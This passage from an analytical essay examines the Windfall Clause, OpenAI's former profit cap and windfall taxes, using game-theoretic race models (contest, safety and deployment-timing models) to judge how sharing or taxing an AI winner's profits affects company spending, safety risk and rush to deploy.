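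The third route is to sell the technology to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two thirds, leaving shareholders with $1 trillion. If the company sold it for $2.4 trillion, the clause would take two thirds of that, leaving shareholders with $800 billion.

That answer assumes that the clause takes the same share of the sale price as it would have taken of the profits. Under the illustrative brackets, the share depends on how the profits are spread over time. A company that made $2.34 trillion in one year would owe about $245 billion, but if it sold the technology in two halves, making $1.17 trillion in each of two years, it would owe only about $21 billion in total. The contract could close this gap by adding up profits over many years.

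An earlier sale is harder to prevent. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, another post by the law student, describes a company that sells or licenses its unfinished technology for a lump sum before anyone can be sure what it is worth. If the buyer acted in good faith, an English court would not undo the sale, and the distributor could claim only damages.

Those damages might be small. English courts compensate only for losses that both sides could have foreseen as "not unlikely" when they signed, and they ignore chances that amount to "remote speculation". The distributor would have to persuade a judge that the company had been on its way to earning more than 1% of the world's output, which would sound outlandish until it happened.

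A court can sometimes order a company to keep a promise instead of paying damages, a remedy called specific performance. It rarely does so when the promise was to pay money, since damages are also money, and it will not do so if the company received nothing in return. A company with windfall profits might therefore save money by breaking the contract, even if it had to pay damages. If it owed $245 billion a year and thought it had an even chance of beating the claim in court, it could spend up to about $120 billion on the case and still expect to come out ahead. Anyone drafting a clause today has far less to spend on finding the loopholes first.

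The student proposes several fixes but finds none foolproof. The two sides could let a panel of experts set any damages, although the company would try to appoint people who doubt that AI will ever produce a windfall. They could state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, but the student thinks English courts would probably strike this out as a penalty. The most promising fix is for the company to promise a special class of shares instead of money. The distributor could not buy such shares anywhere else, so a court would be more likely to order the company to hand them over.

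The student planned to cover seven common-law jurisdictions in the series, which opens with *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, but shelved the project in 2023. The student expects similar problems in other common-law systems but has not shown that they exist there. American law may be more favorable to the clause in one respect, because it implies a duty of good faith in contracts, while English courts are often hostile to such duties.

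Even a perfect contract needs a court that can enforce it. A company with profits above 1% of gross world product would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit that it might bribe or threaten the people responsible for enforcing the contract. They suggest choosing a legal system with a wide reach and giving the distributor part ownership of the company and access to any AI that could help the company in court. These measures would help if the company fought the contract in court, but would do little if it had stopped obeying judges.

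### Investors, managers and governments

An investor choosing between two similar laboratories would prefer the one that had not promised to give its profits away. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, because that preference would make the more public-spirited company less likely to win. In the contest model, if one of two equal rivals pledged a tenth of the prize, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 47%, and if it pledged half, to 33%. A company that signed alone would therefore be much less likely to win if its pledge were large enough to slow the race.

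O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could pay in shares and give new investors a claim on windfall profits that ranks ahead of the distributor's. Larks replied that paying in shares changes little, because a company can always sell shares for cash or buy them back with cash. The distributor would take the same part of the profits either way.

Exempting new shares would reassure new investors, but it would also let the company escape the clause. Larks describes three founders who sign the clause and then sell exempt shares to successive investors until the shares it covers make up only about 1% of the company, which the founders can then buy back. O'Keefe reported later advice to place a special class of low-value shares in a trust at the time of signing.

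If all the leading companies signed, none would be at a disadvantage, but competition authorities might object. According to the student's post on English law, a widely publicised, industry-wide clause could count as an unlawful arrangement between competitors. The clause would then be void, and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The student thinks this is unlikely, but more plausible during an AI race, when a company's pledge would leave it with less money for research, easing the pressure on its rivals. The legal risk would therefore increase the more the clause slowed the race.

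Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause could make winning more attractive if the winning company's chief executive decides where the donations go. A founder who owns 10% of a company would ordinarily receive 10% of its profits. If the company gave away half its profits, the founder would receive only 5%, but might direct the donated half to favourite causes. Rivals with opposite politics would then have more reason to fear losing.

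The report's sketches avoid this by sending the money to outside bodies, such as a trust for every living person or a fund managed by experts. Larks answered that, as far as he knew, no company had set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would have great freedom in designing one. He proposed that companies name the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every company.

The simplest alternative is for governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose such a tax, and a private contract could not prevent one. They think a clause is easier to achieve, because it requires persuading a few companies instead of a political majority, and that it could share money worldwide, whereas a national tax would mostly benefit one country. They also expect companies to prefer the clause because, unlike a tax, it would earn them goodwill. Their shorter conference paper,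 *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), adds that the contract could release a company from its promise if the combined burden of the clause and taxes became too heavy.

A company would need some release of this kind from its pledge. Larks points out that the clause counts profit before tax, while American law normally limits the deduction for corporate donations to 10% of taxable income. If a government responded to a windfall by raising its tax rate steeply, the company could owe more in taxes and donations combined than its whole profit.

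### What companies have promised since

No leading AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved. In a model by Bova and colleagues, however, companies often have more reason to sign once they know one another's strength.

For six years OpenAI had something similar. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond the limit would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. This was closer to Bostrom's proposal than to the later schedule, because investors would keep nothing above the limit. It probably did little to slow OpenAI down, since a hundredfold return is still a strong incentive to move quickly.

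OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in May that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Investors had also pressed for a change. Earlier that year, the Japanese company SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This is the best real-world evidence for the objection about investors. OpenAI's promise made it harder to raise the enormous sums it needed to keep up with its rivals, and the company was able to replace that promise before any windfall arrived.

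In exchange, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company's shares and a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The Foundation therefore gained a valuable asset immediately, instead of a claim on profits that might never come. But giving up a fixed percentage of everything a company earns does not make winning less attractive relative to losing, for the same reason that a flat tax on every payoff left the laboratories' choices unchanged in Gan's model. Only the warrant resembles a Windfall Clause, and it depends on the share price, which is harder for a company to hold down than its reported profit.

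Anthropic's main promises are personal. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. These pledges may eventually lead to more giving than a Windfall Clause would, because they apply at any level of profit. But the founders' pledge does not reduce outside investors' returns, so it gives those investors no reason to put less money into the race. If the founders care as much about the causes they will support as about their own fortunes, the pledge may not restrain them much either, because they would have as much reason as before to want Anthropic to win.

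## How sharing the winner's profits affects safety

In the contest model, a pledge to give profits away slows companies down by making winning less valuable. Such a pledge can also leave the losers better off, and a company that would gain something from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners on safety to prevent it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model researchers have used to study this effect. The model deals with safety rather than spending.

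### A race between speed and safety

Each company in the model has a capability, a number that represents its talent, money and other resources. Each also chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

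A company values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the company does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Overtaking gives the follower about a 40% chance of a prize worth 1, for an expected value of about 0.4. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.3 to the follower (a 60% chance of 0.5), so it overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4. The follower could then win only by going below 0.2, which is worth no more to it than losing, so it lets the leader win, with a 60% chance of disaster.

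In general, a follower that trails by Δ holds back if s − Δ is at most (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, and the follower will still hold back. If the lead is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.

In the model, each company's capability is random, with every value from zero to some maximum equally likely. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. With two companies and a maximum of 2, the average risk of disaster is e/2 − e²/12, which is 22.9% when e is 0.5.

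Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### What the Windfall Clause adds

Bova and colleagues added the Windfall Clause to this model as another way to lower enmity. The winner gives away a share k of its prize. Companies may value the donated money less than their own profits. Donation enmity, d, measures how much less, from 0 (they value both equally) to 1 (they find the donated money worthless).

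Winning is now worth 1 − kd. Losing is worth (1 − k)(1 − e) + k(1 − d), because the loser gets value from both what the winner keeps and what it gives away. The donated money is worth the same to both companies, so it cancels out of the gap between winning and losing, which shrinks from e to e(1 − k). Companies' choices depend only on the ratio of this gap to the value of winning, so effective enmity is e(1 − k)/(1 − kd). The leader's safety is its lead divided by effective enmity.

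If companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.3, winning is worth 0.85 and losing is worth 0.6. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.68 instead of 0.4. The table gives results from the same equations for other pledges and for taxes.

| Two companies, maximum capability 2, e = 0.5 | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff per company |
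|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 0.5 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| Half pledged, d = 0.3 | 0.29 | 14.0% | 0.624 |
| Everything pledged, d = 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0.700 |
| 50% tax, d = 1 | 0.5 | 22.9% | 0.289 |
| 90% tax, d = 1 | 0.5 | 22.9% | 0.058 |

The companies in the second row give away half the prize and still expect to be 8% better off, because the prize is more likely to survive. If they pledge everything, winning and losing are worth the same, so nobody has a reason to take risks. Each company's payoff is then 1 − d, which is higher than with no clause if d is below about 0.42.

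A realistic pledge would reduce the risk much less. Under the payment brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, a company with profits of 2% of gross world product would give away about a tenth of them. When d is 0.3, that lowers the risk only from 22.9% to 21.4%.

### When a plain tax changes nothing

The last two rows of the table describe a tax whose revenue the companies regard as worthless. The tax reduces the values of winning and losing by the same proportion, so effective enmity stays at 0.5. The risk remains 22.9% at any rate below 100%, although the companies become much poorer. At 100%, no outcome is worth anything to them, and the model does not determine the risk. Bova and colleagues do not discuss taxes, but this result follows directly from their equations. It is a serious problem for anyone who expects a windfall tax to make companies more careful.

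In this model, a clause improves safety only because the losers value the donated money. For a tax to have the same effect, the government would have to spend the revenue on something AI companies care about. Spending it on hospitals, for example, would do little to make losing the race more acceptable to most shareholders.

This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that the tax reduces the value of losing as much as the value of winning. The value of losing might instead come from a company's existing business, or from the benefits of safe AI to everyone, which a tax on the winner would not reduce. If losing stayed worth 0.5 while a 25% tax cut the value of winning to 0.75, effective enmity would fall to 1/3 and the risk to 15.7%. This is why a smaller prize mattered so much in Gan's model, where each laboratory keeps a valuable business whether or not it wins.

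The other assumption is that a company loses only the prize in a disaster. That may be roughly right for a company with limited liability, which cannot lose more than it is worth, but it is wrong for founders who think the disaster could kill them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows disaster to be worse than getting nothing. If a company in the Armstrong model regards disaster as being as bad as victory is good, the risk is 12.0% without a tax. A 50% tax halves what the company can win but doesn't change how bad it considers disaster, so the risk falls to 8.1%.

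In a model by Roussel and colleagues, each state either pauses development or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it races and wins. By their formulas, if two states are equally capable, small differences in capability matter a lot, and the loser gets nothing, a mutual pause is stable only if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, the threshold falls to 0.8. Sharing the gains may therefore help governments agree on a pause, though no tax authority could make them share.

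### Who receives the money

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and loser value the clause's donations equally. That would not be true if the winning company's chief executive chose the causes, which was Larks's worry about the Windfall Clause. In the worst case, half the prize goes to causes that the winner values as much as its own profits and the loser considers worthless. Winning is then still worth 1, but losing is worth 0.25. This raises effective enmity to 0.75 and the risk of disaster to 32.8%, so the clause makes the race more dangerous.

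The companies could also pay one another. If the winner gave half the prize to its only rival, both would end up with the same amount, and the risk would fall to zero without the two having to agree on which causes to fund. But companies that share profits have less reason to compete on price, so competition authorities would probably object. A donation to causes that both companies like provides part of the safety benefit and keeps them competing.

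### Why everyone has to sign

Companies may not adopt a clause that would make them all better off, because each would prefer that only the others sign. The next table shows what happens when companies decide separately whether to pledge half the prize, with d at 0.3 and everything else as before.

| | Signer's expected payoff | Non-signer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signs | – | 0.578 |
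| Only one signs | 0.548 | 0.648 |
| Both sign | 0.624 | – |

If its rival has signed, a company can expect 0.648 by staying out and 0.624 by joining. If its rival has not signed, it can expect 0.578 by staying out and 0.548 by joining. It does better by staying out in either case, so if both companies reason this way, neither signs.

Bova and colleagues solve this with an assurance contract, under which the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. A company therefore cannot benefit from a rival's pledge without making its own. If the others have signed, its signature raises everyone's payoff from 0.578 to 0.624, so it signs.

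The weakness of this contract is that any company can block it by refusing to sign. A company that cares little about the proposed causes, or expects to win by a wide margin, might well refuse. So might a laboratory whose government sees the race as a matter of national security. A new competitor could also appear after the others had signed. Bova and colleagues leave clauses that apply across borders, or that include competitors other than companies, to later research.

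Most of the leading American AI companies have shown that they can sign a joint agreement. In September 2026, as Gan describes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. No Chinese company signed. The accord includes no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so signing it was a much smaller commitment than pledging a large share of their profits would be.

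### More rivals

More competitors make the race more dangerous, because the two strongest are likely to be closer in capability. Having more competitors also makes companies more willing to sign a strong clause. In the table, maximum capability is fixed at 2 and enmity at 0.5.

| Number of companies | Risk with no clause | Risk with half pledged, d = 0.3 | Companies gain from pledging everything if d is below |
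|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.9% | 14.0% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 31.6% | 20.0% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 45.2% | 30.3% | 0.67 |

With three or more companies, the limit on d is higher than enmity. Without a pledge, the race is then so likely to end in disaster that companies may gain from pledging everything, even if they would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to the chosen causes. But each additional company could also block a contract that every company must sign.

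Crowded races are also more dangerous in other models. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

### Signing early or late

Companies could sign a clause before anyone knows who is ahead, or wait until the leader is clear, when the clause can fit the situation better. In the race where the leader is 0.2 ahead and would otherwise choose safety of 0.4, with d at 0.3, a pledge of 68% of the prize is just enough for the leader to choose complete safety. The leader's expected payoff doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and the follower's rises from 0.2 to 0.64.

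Bova and colleagues find that late clauses are often easier to agree on than early ones, and conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon an early clause once they knew their positions. This seems too optimistic, because they test only whether some clause would still be worth signing. The leader could find some clause worth signing and still want to abandon the one it had already signed.

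Suppose two companies pledge everything early, again with d at 0.3, so the winner's payoff is 0.7. A leader that turns out to be more than 0.35 ahead would rather leave, because without the clause it could have chosen safety above 0.7 and kept the whole prize. In the standard case, the leader is that far ahead 68% of the time.

If such leaders did leave, safety would fall only slightly, because a company with a large lead is fairly safe anyway. The overall risk of disaster would be 1.8%, compared with 22.9% if nobody had signed. But the public would lose most of the money. Weak enforcement is therefore a bigger problem for sharing the gains than for making the race safer, at least in this model.

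### What the race model leaves out

The companies in the Armstrong model make a single choice, and each unit of safety reduces their speed by one unit. Nobody has measured the real trade-off, and some safety work may even help a company win, since customers pay for reliable products. The model's results also depend on the maximum capability. If it is 1 instead of 2, risk-taking matters more, and the risk is 41.7% without a clause and 26.5% with half the profits pledged. If it is 10, the risk is only about 5% even without a clause.

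The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is why pledging everything brings the risk to zero. In Gan's model any laboratory can cause one, and a 12% risk remains even without a contest for the prize, partly because each laboratory still ignores the danger it creates for the others. Setting the same limit on research for every laboratory would lower the risk to 6%. Publishing every advance in capability immediately would have the same effect, because no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear all the danger it added. In practice, laboratories would probably publish late or hold something back, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

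The results also change when companies can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that would both lose their profits in a disaster. If the danger is low, they always race. If it is moderate, they may race or both hold back, since each knows that breaking the truce would restart the race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain companies even if they don't share profits.

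As in *Racing to Ruin*, a flat tax has no effect here because it leaves percentage gains in profit unchanged. A steeply progressive tax could have an effect by reducing those gains. If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, a tax schedule that halved every percentage gain would also halve the level of danger needed to sustain restraint.

The two models give opposite results on secrecy. In the standard case of the Armstrong model, the risk is 22.9% when the companies know each other's capabilities, 18.8% when each knows only its own, and zero when neither knows even its own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because knowing that a rival is close only puts pressure on a company that chooses once, while a company that can respond needs that knowledge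 to detect cheating. Real companies adjust their plans constantly, so the case for openness is probably stronger.

### Companies that copy and people who play

Evolutionary models don't assume that companies calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), companies race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. Unsafe companies avoid the cost of precautions and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. If they move 1.5 times as fast in a short race for a large prize, everyone would be better off being safe when the risk of a setback is above 33%, but safe behaviour spreads only when it is above 78%. Between those levels, unsafe behaviour spreads even though it leaves companies worse off.

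The size of the prize barely affects either threshold, because it raises the rewards of safe and unsafe companies in almost the same proportion. It matters slightly only because the companies also earn a small income along the way. With the model's usual numbers, a 90% tax on the prize alone lowers the upper threshold only from 77.5% to 75.5%, which is further evidence against relying on a plain tax. Sharing the prize lowers the threshold more, to about 64% if the winner gives half of it to causes that both companies value 70% as much as their own profits.

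*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a later version of this model to study cheating. Companies can promise to develop safely, and the promise binds only if both sides agree, as in an assurance contract. Some companies make the promise and then behave unsafely, and either the rival or an outside institution can punish them by slowing them down. With such sanctions, voluntary promises improve the outcome across the range of short races. They can also work better than punishing all unsafe behaviour, which discourages useful innovation when the risk is low.

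The Windfall Clause has no comparable sanction. A cheater in this model loses speed during the race, but under the clause a company owes money only after it has won, when it is hardest to punish. A penalty that took effect earlier, such as losing access to compute, would make the promise to share profits more credible.

People do not always behave like the companies in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a similar race online. In each round, both players in a pair chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one, but raised the chance that the winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The player who got furthest received 100 units of game money.

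Players were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, though the researchers had expected them to be. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. An unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by 80% to 90%. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to take risks than those who were ahead.

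These patterns come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, and they do not prove cause and effect. But they suggest that once one company cuts corners on safety, others may follow even when the danger to themselves is large, so a clause would work best if companies signed it before any of them cut corners. The prize was the same in every game, so the experiment did not test whether sharing it makes people more careful. A version that gave the loser part of the 100 units would test this.

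## How sharing the winner's profits affects the rush to deploy

A company that has built a powerful AI system must decide when to release it. Waiting gives its researchers more time to make the system safe, but a rival may release one first. Tan's model of this decision, published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, gives an exact figure for how much of the prize the winner would have to hand over before rivals stopped deploying too early.

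### When rivals deploy

Two equal rivals, such as companies or countries, compete for a prize V. Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost I. With probability π, the system is safe, and the deployer gives a share S of the prize to its rival and keeps the rest. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and each side loses D. The deployer's expected payoff is therefore (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I, and the rival's is SπV − (1−π)D.

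Each side deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. Both values include the same expected loss from disaster, (1−π)D, so it cancels. Leading and following are worth the same when (1−2S)πV = I, so the rivals deploy once the prize, V, reaches I/((1−2S)π). This preemption threshold doesn't depend on the size of the disaster.

Suppose that I is 10, π is 80%, D is 100 and the loser gets nothing. Tan's formulas then give three thresholds.

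| | Formula | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals deploy | I/π | 12.5 |
| Deployment pays for the deployer | (I + (1−π)D)/π | 37.5 |
| Deployment pays for both sides together | (I + 2(1−π)D)/π | 62.5 |

With a prize of 30, a developer that deploys expects to gain 24 from the prize, but loses 20 to the risk of disaster and 10 to the investment, for a net loss of 6. If its rival deploys instead, the developer saves the 10 but wins nothing and still loses 20 to the risk of disaster. It would rather lose 6 than 20, so it deploys, although both sides would be better off if neither did. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that companies in her own model keep racing even when they expect to lose by it for the same reason, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

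Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". Its width is the second threshold minus the first, or 25. (Tan's paper subtracts them in the opposite order, which would make the width negative, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If D doubles to 200, the rivals still deploy at 12.5, but deployment benefits the deployer only from 62.5, so the region becomes twice as wide.

Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. In a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan observes that in a normal market nobody builds a product with a 50% chance of exploding. In the model, two rivals would release such a product for a prize of 20, even though, with D at 100, releasing it would benefit the deployer only if the prize were at least 120.

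Safety research narrows the gap quickly. Tan assumes that the chance of disaster shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so if four years of research make deployment 80% safe, eight years make it 96% safe. The rivals' threshold for deploying would then be 10.4, and deployment would benefit them jointly from 18.75. But neither can risk spending the extra four years if it expects the other to deploy first.

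### Sharing the prize and taxing it

If the loser receives 40% of the prize, the preemption threshold rises from 12.5 to 62.5, the point where deployment starts to benefit the two sides combined. The deployer also breaks even there, so the danger zone disappears. In general, the required share is (1−π)D/(I + 2(1−π)D). It rises with the size of the disaster, to 44% if D is 200, but never exceeds half. Since nobody knows D or π, Tan recommends setting the share too high rather than too low, because a delay does far less harm than a catastrophe.

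A tax on the winner has to be twice as large as a payment to the loser to have the same effect. When the winner pays the loser a dollar, winning becomes worth a dollar less and losing a dollar more, so the gap between them narrows by two dollars. A dollar of tax narrows it by only one. Adding a tax without deductions to Tan's equations gives a threshold of I/((1−t)π), so the tax rate would have to be 80% to match a 40% share for the rival. A 50% tax raises the threshold only to 25.

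A tax that takes half the prize and refunds half the investment leaves the threshold at 12.5, because it halves both sides of the comparison. If only a successful winner can deduct its costs, a 50% tax raises the threshold to 15, and raising it to 62.5 would take a rate of about 95%.

Even the tax without deductions depends on I being large. A developer spends much of its budget for chips and training before it decides whether to release the system, and money already spent doesn't affect that decision. If the remaining cost were 1 instead of 10, the rivals would deploy at a prize of 1.25, and it would take a tax of nearly 98% to delay them until deployment was profitable for both. Sharing is much less sensitive to the remaining cost, since the required share rises only to 49%.

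Tan presents the Windfall Clause as a way of paying the loser, but the version that O'Keefe and colleagues drafted would fund good causes instead. If both rivals value those causes equally, the donation is worth the same to each and cancels out, just as the disaster does. The pledge then works like a tax without deductions, and would have to be 80%. A pledge of 10%, which is realistic under the clause's payment schedule, raises the threshold only to 13.9. How much the companies value the causes doesn't matter here, although it was decisive in Bova and colleagues' model.

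### Developers who trust only themselves

Tan argues that developers often believe their own safety work is better than their rivals'. Such a developer has another reason to deploy first, because it thinks a disaster is more likely if a rival does. Tan calls the strength of this reason the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safe deployment.

If a developer puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the premium is 5 and the developer's threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If it puts the rival's chance at 70%, the premium covers the whole investment, and the developer would deploy even with no prize. The size of the disaster now matters, and a larger D gives the developer more reason to hurry. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI accident, often called a warning shot, could speed up the race by making developers more afraid of one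 another's systems.

A tax cannot take any of this premium, because it isn't money. With the five-point difference, an 80% tax without deductions raises the threshold to 31.25, half the level it reaches between rivals that trust each other equally. A 50% tax with full refunds lowers the threshold from 6.25 to zero, because the state pays half the investment while the developer keeps the whole premium.

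When two rivals each rush because they believe they are the safer developer, at least one of them is mistaken. An independent safety test that both accepted might correct the mistake, but a tax would not.

### When danger leads to restraint

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace of development and a faster, riskier one. The country that reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x of being first, where x is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

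A country that accelerates alone can expect to gain (0.5−x)(A−B). If c is larger than that, neither country has a reason to break a truce. The next table shows this for A = 100, B = 20 and x = 20%, where the gain is 24.

| A country's expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | 6 |

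When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country does best to hold back if its rival does. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is worth 24 more than holding back in both columns, so a race is also stable. The danger cancels out for the same reason as in Tan's model.

The two models therefore differ mainly in what each side expects of the other. Tan describes a race already under way, in which "the opponent's acceleration is the default", while Abraham and colleagues allow for a rival that might stop. A tax could help in Abraham and colleagues' model. With c at 10, taking half of the winner's 100 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 24 to 9, which is enough to make a truce stable. A payment of 25 from winner to loser has the same effect. If the tax also took half of the loser's 20, the gain would be 12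 and the dilemma would remain.

Restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries collect smaller returns in each round until AGI arrives. With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, countries that commit to one pace throughout will hold back if the normal pace earns about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn 14 more. In today's market, however, the faster developer probably earns more.

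In Tan's model, both developers can also choose to wait if neither is certain that the other will deploy. Assume again that the prize is 30, and that neither side gains or loses anything if both wait. Deploying means an expected loss of 6, and waiting means an expected loss of 20 if the rival deploys. A developer is therefore better off waiting if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is below 30%. The same calculation with a 50% tax gives the following results.

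| Prize of 30 | Expected loss from deploying | Developer waits if the chance that its rival deploys is below |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6 | 30% |
| 50% tax, full refund | 13 | 65% |
| 50% tax, only the winner deducts | 14 | 70% |
| 50% tax, no deductions | 18 | 90% |

None of these taxes stops a developer that is certain its rival will deploy, but all of them, including the tax with full refunds, make a truce much easier for one that is unsure. This is because the state takes half of the gains and bears none of the developer's loss in a disaster. The best argument for taxing the prize in a race to deploy may be that it reduces how much rivals have to trust each other.

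A developer's expectations of its rival depend partly on what it can see. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies whose decisions to stop are final. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger makes both companies stop earlier if each sees immediately when the other stops. If each finds out slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. In one version of the model, they always do so if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Faster detection can also backfire for a while, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

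Tan sees a different problem with monitoring. It reduces the pressure to rush while both developers are far from deploying, but a developer that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with sharing the winner's profits, so that the developer that is behind has less to lose.

The heads of the leading companies say they would stop if others did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying so in January 2026, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Such statements are easy to make, but they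 suggest that the companies' situation is closer to the RAND model with a large c than to a race that nobody would leave.

### Unequal rivals, smaller prizes and broken promises

Tan assumes two identical rivals. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets rivals value winning differently and finds that only the most reckless player determines how much danger the others will accept. A tax or sharing agreement that left out one serious rival could therefore achieve very little. In Tan's example, the companies covered might wait for a prize of 62.5, but the company left out would still deploy at 12.5.

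Economists disagree about the effect of adding more rivals. Polborn finds that extra players make everyone less reckless, but a later paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, finds that a crowded race is more dangerous. In Tan's model the disaster still cancels out, but the winner has to give away more as rivals are added. With three rivals, the winner would have to give away 57% of the prize, split between the two losers, and the equivalent tax is 86%. With five, the figures are 73% and 91%. Sharing loses some of its advantage over a tax because each loser gets only part of what the winner pays.

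The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything may also be wrong. The 2026 essay *The AGI Windfall Mirage* argues that the first laboratory to reach AGI will not capture the expected windfall. It criticizes the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, for example. Business applications make up about 80% of the prospectus's $28.5 trillion potential market, and that share is roughly four times the current world market for IT and software. Abraham and colleagues add that a country that comes second may benefit from the first country's work.

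If a loser can expect a good share of the market anyway, rivals have less need for an agreement. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, OpenAI trailed Anthropic but still had 37% of the two companies' combined revenue. If the loser kept 37% of the prize after AGI, the rivals in Tan's example would wait until it reached 48. But today's sales are poor evidence about a market in which only one company has AGI.

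Part of the prize may also be impossible to share. If half of its value is military power or prestige, splitting the money equally raises the threshold only to 25.

The weakest assumption is that the winner will pay. If the rivals see only an even chance that it will, a promised 40% counts as 20%, and the threshold falls from 62.5 to 20.8. They could offset some distrust by promising more. An equal split with an 80% chance of payment would bring the threshold back to 62.5. But no promise is worth much if the winner is as dominant as Tan assumes. A loser could rely more on something it received before deployment, such as shares in its rival, than on a promise.

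### A 50% tax in three models

The contest model covers how much companies spend, the safety model how careful they are, and Tan's model how soon they deploy. The table compares a 50% tax in each model's standard case with a payment to the loser of a quarter of the prize. In the safety model, each company values a dollar held by its rival half as much as a dollar of its own.

| Two rivals | No tax | 50% tax, no deductions | 50% tax, full refund | A quarter of the prize goes to the loser |
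|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest: spending per company | 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Safety: risk of disaster | 22.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% (no costs to refund) | 13.6% |
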